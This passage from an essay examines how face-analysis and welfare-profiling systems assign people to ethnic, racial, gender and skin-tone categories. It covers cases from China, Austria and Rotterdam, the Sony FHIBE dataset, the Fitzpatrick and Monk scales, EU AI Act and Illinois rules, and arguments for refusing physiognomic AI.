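The vendors' software uses an official ethnic category. China's government recognises 56 ethnic groups and prints the holder's group on each identity card. The software guesses a person's group from their face, which lets the police apply the state's classification to people in the street without stopping them. A passer-by would not know that the software had raised an alarm and so could not dispute it.

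Outside Xinjiang, most alarms would probably be false because Uyghurs make up a small share of the population. If one person in 1,000 in a city were Uyghur, software that correctly classified 99 per cent of Uyghurs and 99 per cent of everyone else would raise about ten false alarms for each correct one.

In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to several of these companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii and SenseTime. The restrictions limited their access to American technology but did not require any Chinese police force to stop using such software. The number of forces that still use it is not publicly known.

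### Published lists against official discretion

Defenders of profiling compare it with the officials who would otherwise decide. Two caseworkers may treat the same client differently, and neither may be able to say exactly why. A published list of categories, applied uniformly, produces the same result in every office and lets outsiders look for mistakes. Achterhold and colleagues mention consistency as a presumed advantage of profiling models and cite research in which the models predicted more accurately than people.

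Austria supplies some evidence for this view. Critics learned that care obligations counted only against women because Synthesis had put it in writing. A caseworker who made the same assumption would have kept it in her head. The AMS also reported that its caseworkers rated job seekers' prospects lower than the software did. Allhutter and colleagues doubt that prejudice was the reason, since a caseworker might simply be cautious about a vulnerable client. But without the software's forecasts there would have been nothing to compare the caseworkers with. (Its documentation was far from complete. The system had 96 separate models, and Synthesis published accuracy figures for only a few.)

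Rotterdam's model did badly, but it gives defenders of machine profiling their best argument, which is that researchers can run experiments on a model that they can't run on an official. Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. The average gap between women's and men's scores was 0.01 in the original data but almost 0.02 when only gender differed, because other characteristics had partly hidden the effect of gender.

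But the journalists needed nearly two years to get the material, and Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of places they contacted that gave them so much. Even then, the city released the training data by accident, in the code of a web page. Feathers (2023) writes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming. The journalists never got the "fraud" and "no fraud" labels, so they couldn't find out whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others.

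An institution can also fail to check a system that is easy to check. Rotterdam's code included a test for whether certain groups were over-represented among high scores, but the city never ran it. Lighthouse Reports writes in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Van Schie and colleagues argue that a careful reading of Rotterdam's categories would have exposed the bias before the model went into use. If so, publishing them in 2017 might have spared some people an investigation.

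In Rotterdam, too, caseworkers' judgement still affected who came under suspicion. The model applied the same rules to every comment, but one caseworker might write about a client's attitude and another might not. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have such comments on file, and for the migrant worker that Lighthouse Reports simulated, the lack of comments raised the score slightly. The caseworkers' judgement was harder to find among the model's 315 inputs than in a decision signed by a named caseworker.

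The Xandr file lists categories such as "Easily Deflated" without saying how suppliers decided who belonged in them. Readers can object to a category, but they can't use the file to check whether a label was applied correctly.

The apartheid government published its racial categories in full, and people could appeal their classification. Officials' discretion made the system erratic, but removing it would have made the system more predictable without making it any less unjust. A lenient official was sometimes a family's only hope of staying together. Similarly, an audit that reduced false alarms from the cameras used to identify Uyghurs would help people whom the software mistakes for Uyghurs, but it would also help the police find actual Uyghurs.

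## Ways to revise, replace or forbid the categories

Each proposal for changing the categories addresses only some of the complaints about them. For example, a warning that a race label records a stranger's impression addresses the complaint that the label is invalid, but it would not have helped anyone classified by race under apartheid. Each proposal also has drawbacks, and some of them harm the people it is meant to protect.

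### Saying whose judgement a label records

The easiest change is to rename the label. If a dataset's makers call a column "perceived race" instead of "race", users are less likely to mistake an annotator's impression for a fact. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, explain that people's own descriptions are appropriate for measuring how a system treats those who identify in a certain way, and outsiders' labels for measuring how it treats those who look a certain way. Computer-generated faces can only have outsiders' labels, because there is no real person to ask.

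However, later users can still drop the word "perceived". Dataset makers can offer more protection by publishing every annotator's answer, so that users can see when a face was labeled "Southeast Asian" by two votes to one. Storing the answers costs little, but collecting enough of them is expensive. For skin tone, Schumann and colleagues recommend ten annotators per image, two in each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

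A datasheet is a document that answers a standard set of questions about a dataset, including who made it, why, and where the labels came from. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, modelling it on the datasheets that come with electronic components. Dataset makers rarely explain how they chose their categories, a problem datasheets address.

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and territories, which Sony's AI researchers built to test software for bias. FHIBE is one of the most thorough examples of documenting where labels come from. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists the source of every kind of label, so a reader can see that ancestry came from the person pictured, head pose from an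 annotator and shutter speed from the camera.

The makers of a dataset write its datasheet themselves, and even careful makers make mistakes. In one place, for example, FHIBE's datasheet lists gender identity and biological sex among the things people reported about themselves. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), the team deliberately collected pronouns instead. A datasheet can also describe a bad taxonomy clearly, just as apartheid law set out its racial categories.

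### Asking the people in the pictures

Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* sets out a rule for labeling people: participants report their own demographic details, and annotators label only what they can observe. FHIBE's makers wanted to avoid guessing these details or using photographs without permission, so they paid participants to submit pictures of themselves. Participants chose their ancestry from five world regions, with narrower options such as Western Africa, and could pick as many as applied. The pronoun options were four sets of pronouns, "none of the above" and "prefer not to say".

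The supplement says the team asked for pronouns because gender identity and sex can be dangerous to reveal in a public dataset, whereas people usually share their pronouns openly. The team asked about geographic ancestry instead of race because countries have no common list of races and France restricts the collection of racial data. The supplement acknowledges that some people don't know their ancestry, and that neither ancestry nor pronouns necessarily match a person's appearance. The regions are also somewhat arbitrary, since "Asia" covers both Iraqis and Japanese people, whom FairFace's makers had deliberately separated.

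Participants in Sony's dataset can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then removes their pictures and emails everyone who has the dataset, telling them to delete the old version, but it can't undo research or software already produced with the pictures. ImageNet's makers had no such arrangement, and the categories they deleted survived in other people's copies.

#### What consent cost

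Sony's team paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept 36 per cent of them. It spent roughly another $450,000 on checking, lawyers and a data platform, not counting the time of 25 staff. Each published image cost about $74 in total. If the payments for images rose in proportion, a collection the size of FairFace would cost more than $3 million for the pictures alone. Developers could afford such prices for a test set, but not for the hundreds of millions of images they use for training.

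Paying people also attracted fraud. Vendors offered more for pictures of hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people, which gave participants a reason to submit photographs of strangers. The "self-reported" ancestry attached to such a photograph is the submitter's guess. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images, linked to 1,718 supposed participants. It then searched for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures of 14 of them online, which suggests that about 3.5 per cent of those remaining were suspicious too.

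Sony excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington from its dataset, which was meant to make software fairer. The reason was presumably that those states have privacy laws to protect people's faces.

#### What the extra detail revealed

FHIBE records hairstyles, poses, lighting and much else to help find the causes of gaps between groups. Face detectors did better on people who use "she" than on people who use "he". For one detector, much of the difference came from pictures with no visible hair. The men in these were often bald, which made their faces harder to find, while the women usually wore close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear.

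Researchers found that software for checking whether two pictures show the same person did worse on women, and they traced this to women's more varied hairstyles. Knowing the cause, a developer can make the software handle new hairstyles without collecting more women's faces or building a gender classifier. The researchers still needed people's pronouns to notice the gap.

Self-description can't replace perceived labels in every audit. FHIBE's self-reported labels can be used to test whether software works for Sicilian women, but not to study how a landlord treats a Sicilian woman he assumes is an Arab.

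### Skin tone in place of race

Researchers who want to avoid racial categories often label skin tone instead, which seems closer to a physical measurement. Two scales are common.

| | FairFace's race list | Fitzpatrick scale | Monk scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Balancing a face dataset | Predicting how skin reacts to ultraviolet light | Describing the skin tones people see |
| Options | 7 | 6 (4 at first) | 10 |
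| Basis for the label | The whole face | Questions about burning and tanning, or colour patches | Colour swatches |

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in the 1970s for patients about to receive ultraviolet treatment, and later added the two darkest types. *Gender Shades*, the audit of commercial gender classifiers, made the scale popular in research on face software, but it is a poor guide to colour because it is about sunburn. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites evidence that people with darker skin, in particular, find the scale less inclusive than others.

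The sociologist Ellis Monk designed his scale to cover a wider range of skin tones, and Google released it in 2022. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) had more than 1,700 volunteers rate their own skin, then compared the ratings with measurements from a colorimeter, a device that records colour under standard light. Measured colour and a few other factors explained 57 per cent of the variation in Monk ratings but only 30 per cent of the variation in Fitzpatrick ratings. Both scales mostly capture lightness. The full range of hue among the volunteers, from pinkish to yellowish, shifted a Monk rating by little more than one step.

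#### How well annotators agree

For *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had extra annotators check 1,000 people's labels on the ten-step Monk scale. The annotators chose exactly the same step 38.8 per cent of the time and came within one step 88 per cent of the time. Random choices would have matched exactly 10 per cent of the time and come within one step 28 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was (0.388 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.32 for exact matches and (0.88 − 0.28) / 0.72 = 0.83 for matches within one step.

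Matias and colleagues also report a reliability score of 0.935, where 1 is perfect, for the same labels. The score is so high partly because near misses lower it only slightly, and partly because the sample contained equal numbers of people from each step and annotators seldom confuse the lightest skin with the darkest. Forgiving near misses is reasonable on a scale, where step 4 is close to step 5, but there is no comparable way to say how close "Latino" is to "Middle Eastern".

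Schumann and colleagues, who include Monk, asked annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana to rate pictures of 19 people on Monk's ten-step skin tone scale. Annotators within a region agreed closely, but the regions differed systematically. In a smaller test, professional photographers in India tended to put one person at steps 3 to 5, while those in the United States tended to put the same person at 5 to 7. The median answer across all five regions was within one step of Monk's own label for 18 of the 19 people. This is a fairly generous standard, since it usually accepts three of the ten steps.

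Monk's finer scale may not make people agree more about skin tone. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, had 165 people rate pictures using one scale or the other and found no significant difference in agreement between the scales. People agreed more about pictures of faces than about patches of skin, perhaps because they also infer race from a face.

#### Race returns through the annotators

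Cook and colleagues found stronger evidence that race affects skin-tone labels. They showed volunteers photographs of four Black and four White people whose skin lightness they had measured. At the same measured lightness, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White volunteers all rated the Black people about two steps darker on the Monk scale. A person's skin would have to be more than 17 units darker to shift the ratings as much. The volunteers' own skin ranged from about 30 to 70 on this lightness measure.

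Eight people are too few to establish how large the effect is, but the effect fits earlier experiments in which the race people saw in a grey face changed how light it looked to them. Cook and colleagues were also promoting their own scale, which showed the same bias. So dataset makers can replace "Black" and "White" with ten neutral swatches and still collect labels that partly record race. A colorimeter avoids the problem, but it can only be used when the person is present.

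Some researchers barely try to separate skin tone from race. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 papers with skin-tone labels and found four that used racial words for the labels. One had the categories "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks".

#### What a skin-tone scale leaves out

Even perfectly accurate skin-tone labels would miss much of what people mean by race. A Korean woman and a Swedish woman may get the same label, but software and employers can still treat them differently.

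Face recognition shows how hard it is to separate skin tone from race. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes two experiments on why software mistakes African Americans for one another more often than it does white people. Neither gave clear evidence that darker skin itself was the cause. But *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) cites a study that compared measured skin reflectance with self-reported race as predictors of how long a camera took to capture a face and how well two pictures of the same person matched. Reflectance was the better predictor. The results are compatible if dark skin makes some cameras work less well but something else makes software confuse strangers.

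An auditor may therefore need both kinds of label. Xiang and colleagues found larger gaps between groups defined by skin tone and ancestry together than between groups defined by either alone. Part of this is expected, because dividing people into smaller groups produces more extreme results. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) measures race and skin tone separately in generated pictures. Of the image generators tested, Imagen 4 Fast gave people the least varied skin tones, and lighter ones on average than two of the others. An auditor who counted only races could miss a generator that draws many Black people but gives nearly all of them light skin.

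A more radical option is to stop labelling groups and instead ask people how similar faces look. *A View From Somewhere* (2023) describes a model trained on such judgements. Researchers could then derive classifiers for particular attributes from what the model had learned, although it was trained without labels for them. The paper presents this as an advantage because it avoids asking annotators for sensitive labels. The risk is that a system with no list of groups may still learn enough to sort people into them.

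### Letting the people labelled choose the list

With most of these changes, the people who made the taxonomy still decide its categories. FHIBE's participants had a little more say, because for many questions they could choose "not listed" and write their own answer. The team kept those written answers private, so users of the dataset can see that a participant rejected the listed options but not what that person would have preferred.

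Participants could instead help write the list of categories. But the people affected may disagree, as they did over letting Americans give more than one race. Someone also has to decide whom to consult and how to word the question.

The background on which skin tone scales are shown can change which one people prefer. Cook and colleagues asked volunteers whether the Monk scale or the team's own scale better matched their skin. On a grey background, every racial group preferred the team's scale. On a white background, Asian, Hispanic and White volunteers preferred the Monk scale, while Black volunteers still preferred the team's. A company that consulted people using only a white background could therefore truthfully report that most groups preferred the Monk scale.

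### Withdrawing a category from sale

A company can also stop selling a label. In February 2020 Google told developers that its image-labelling service would tag people as "person" instead of "man" or "woman", because appearance doesn't reveal gender. The service continued to estimate joy, sorrow, anger and surprise from faces.

Microsoft went further in June 2022, when it announced that its face service would stop estimating emotion, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. Existing customers had a year to adapt. Microsoft kept features that locate a face or detect glasses and blur, and continued to offer identification to approved customers.

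These withdrawals did little obvious harm to the people pictured, but the labels stayed on the market. Rondina and colleagues could still run their Down syndrome tests on gender classifiers from Amazon and Clarifai.

Removing an option from a fixed list also has little effect on newer models, which let users type any category. Google's models, for example, have edited faces to look gay and picked one of two faces as the more competent. To withdraw a category from such a model, a company has to train it to decline a range of questions, and whether it refuses may depend on how a question is worded.

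### What the EU AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that are illegal throughout the European Union. The rules below have applied since February 2025.

| Inference | Rule in Article 5 |
|---|---|
| Race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life, sexual orientation | Ban on sorting individuals this way by their biometric data |
| Emotion, from biometric data | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
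| Risk of committing a crime | Ban if the forecast is based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Gender, age, disability, intelligence, trustworthiness | No ban on the inference as such |

People have often been persecuted for the traits in the first row. The biometric ban applies whether or not the software is accurate, which suits categories whose main fault is that they are politically loaded. "Trustworthy" and "intelligent" have a different fault, since nobody has shown that a face reveals either. The ban omits both, though other rules, including those on data protection and social scoring, may still apply to particular uses.

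The emotion rule rests partly on doubts about validity. An explanatory passage in the Act mentions "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions. A shop may still use such a system on its customers if it tells them. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the 2026 amendments did not delay the Act's transparency duties, which include the duty to tell customers.

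#### The exemption for datasets

The ban on inferring race and the other listed traits does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Without this exemption, a developer who sorted training pictures by race to check that none was missing might break the law. But the exemption also lets people create labels that someone else could use to train a race classifier. Using that classifier to sort individuals would be illegal in the EU, though not necessarily elsewhere. Another exemption covers categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

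Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans inferring someone's race from biometric data but not sorting people by skin or eye colour. If annotators' skin-tone labels partly record race, as Cook and colleagues found, software trained on those labels could legally sort people into groups similar to racial ones.

#### The amendments of 2026

The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). It added two bans to Article 5, and both have applied since 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The bans concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*), so neither adds a trait to the list of forbidden inferences.

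Two other changes matter more for profiling. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that many duties for high-risk systems will not apply until 2027 or 2028. The Act's high-risk category includes much emotion recognition, as well as sorting people by sensitive or protected traits in ways the Act does not ban. Orrick also reports that the amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This makes audits easier to conduct, although some of the duties they might help to enforce have been delayed.

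### Two Illinois laws

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it scans the geometry of someone's face. Once the person has agreed, the Act does not restrict which categories the company may sort them into.

An amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use postal codes as a stand-in for one. An employer can score applicants' faces for trustworthiness without breaking this law, but not if the scores discriminate by race. Proving such discrimination requires knowing or estimating the applicants' race. The EU's list of banned inferences doesn't require comparing results by race, but it covers only the traits that legislators thought to include.

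### The argument for refusing

Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, reject all "physiognomic AI", meaning software used to judge people's character, status or prospects from their bodies or behaviour. They argue that it revives physiognomy and phrenology on a large scale and is inherently oppressive and unjust. On that view, the practice should not exist, even with better data, fairer error rates and more documentation.

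They want legislators to declare such software unfair and deceptive by definition, so that a regulator would not have to prove harm in each case. They also want biometric privacy laws to prohibit it, and they propose banning it in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels.

The experiments on character, crime and sexuality support much of Stark and Hutson's argument. Kosinski and colleagues found a weak link between faces and politics, but this does not refute the argument, because an inference can be unjust even if it is slightly better than chance. A product that claimed to reveal a person's politics on such evidence would still be deceptive.

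**Medicine.** Stark and Hutson's definition of physiognomic AI also mentions inferences about a person's "body composition", and disability is a protected status in many countries. Read literally, the definition would cover software that suggests a genetic syndrome from a child's face. That software differs from a trustworthiness detector because a genetic test can show whether the suggestion is right, the family has come for a diagnosis, and the doctor is supposed to act in the child's interest. A ban needs an exception for software used under similar conditions, but not for every product called medical. Otherwise, a company could sell a "screening tool" to schools that want to avoid difficult pupils.

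**Accessibility.** A blind person may want to know that the stranger approaching her looks like a smiling woman of about thirty. Sighted people form that impression at once, so withholding it from her does little to protect the stranger. Microsoft made an exception for Seeing AI, its app for blind people, which kept some of the features the company withdrew from general sale. The app could say "long hair, smiling" instead of "female, happy", but the user would then have to work out what other people see without effort. This argument supports describing people's appearance, but it gives no reason to tell her that the stranger looks dishonest.

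**Discrimination audits.** A strict ban on inferring race would have stopped Girrbach and colleagues from finding that people labelled Middle Eastern appear unusually often beside words about crime. They could not have used self-reported labels instead, because nobody can ask the millions of people in web images how they identify. The EU's exemption for datasets is a reasonable solution, since an auditor needs group totals and does not have to act on any one person's label.

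None of these three uses requires software to label people as criminal, gay or trustworthy. An auditor checking whether a model classifies Black men as criminals needs race labels and the model's outputs, but not a list of people who look like criminals. Refusal is therefore much easier to defend for character, crime and sexuality than for age, gender or race.

Refusal also limits research. Kosinski and colleagues had to try predicting people's politics from their faces before they could warn that faces reveal something about it. Sony's terms for FHIBE forbid anyone to use the pictures to evaluate tools for biometric categorisation, emotion recognition or "physiognomic recognition". The people pictured have good reason to want that rule, but it also stops a critic from using FHIBE to show that a company's trustworthiness detector is biased.
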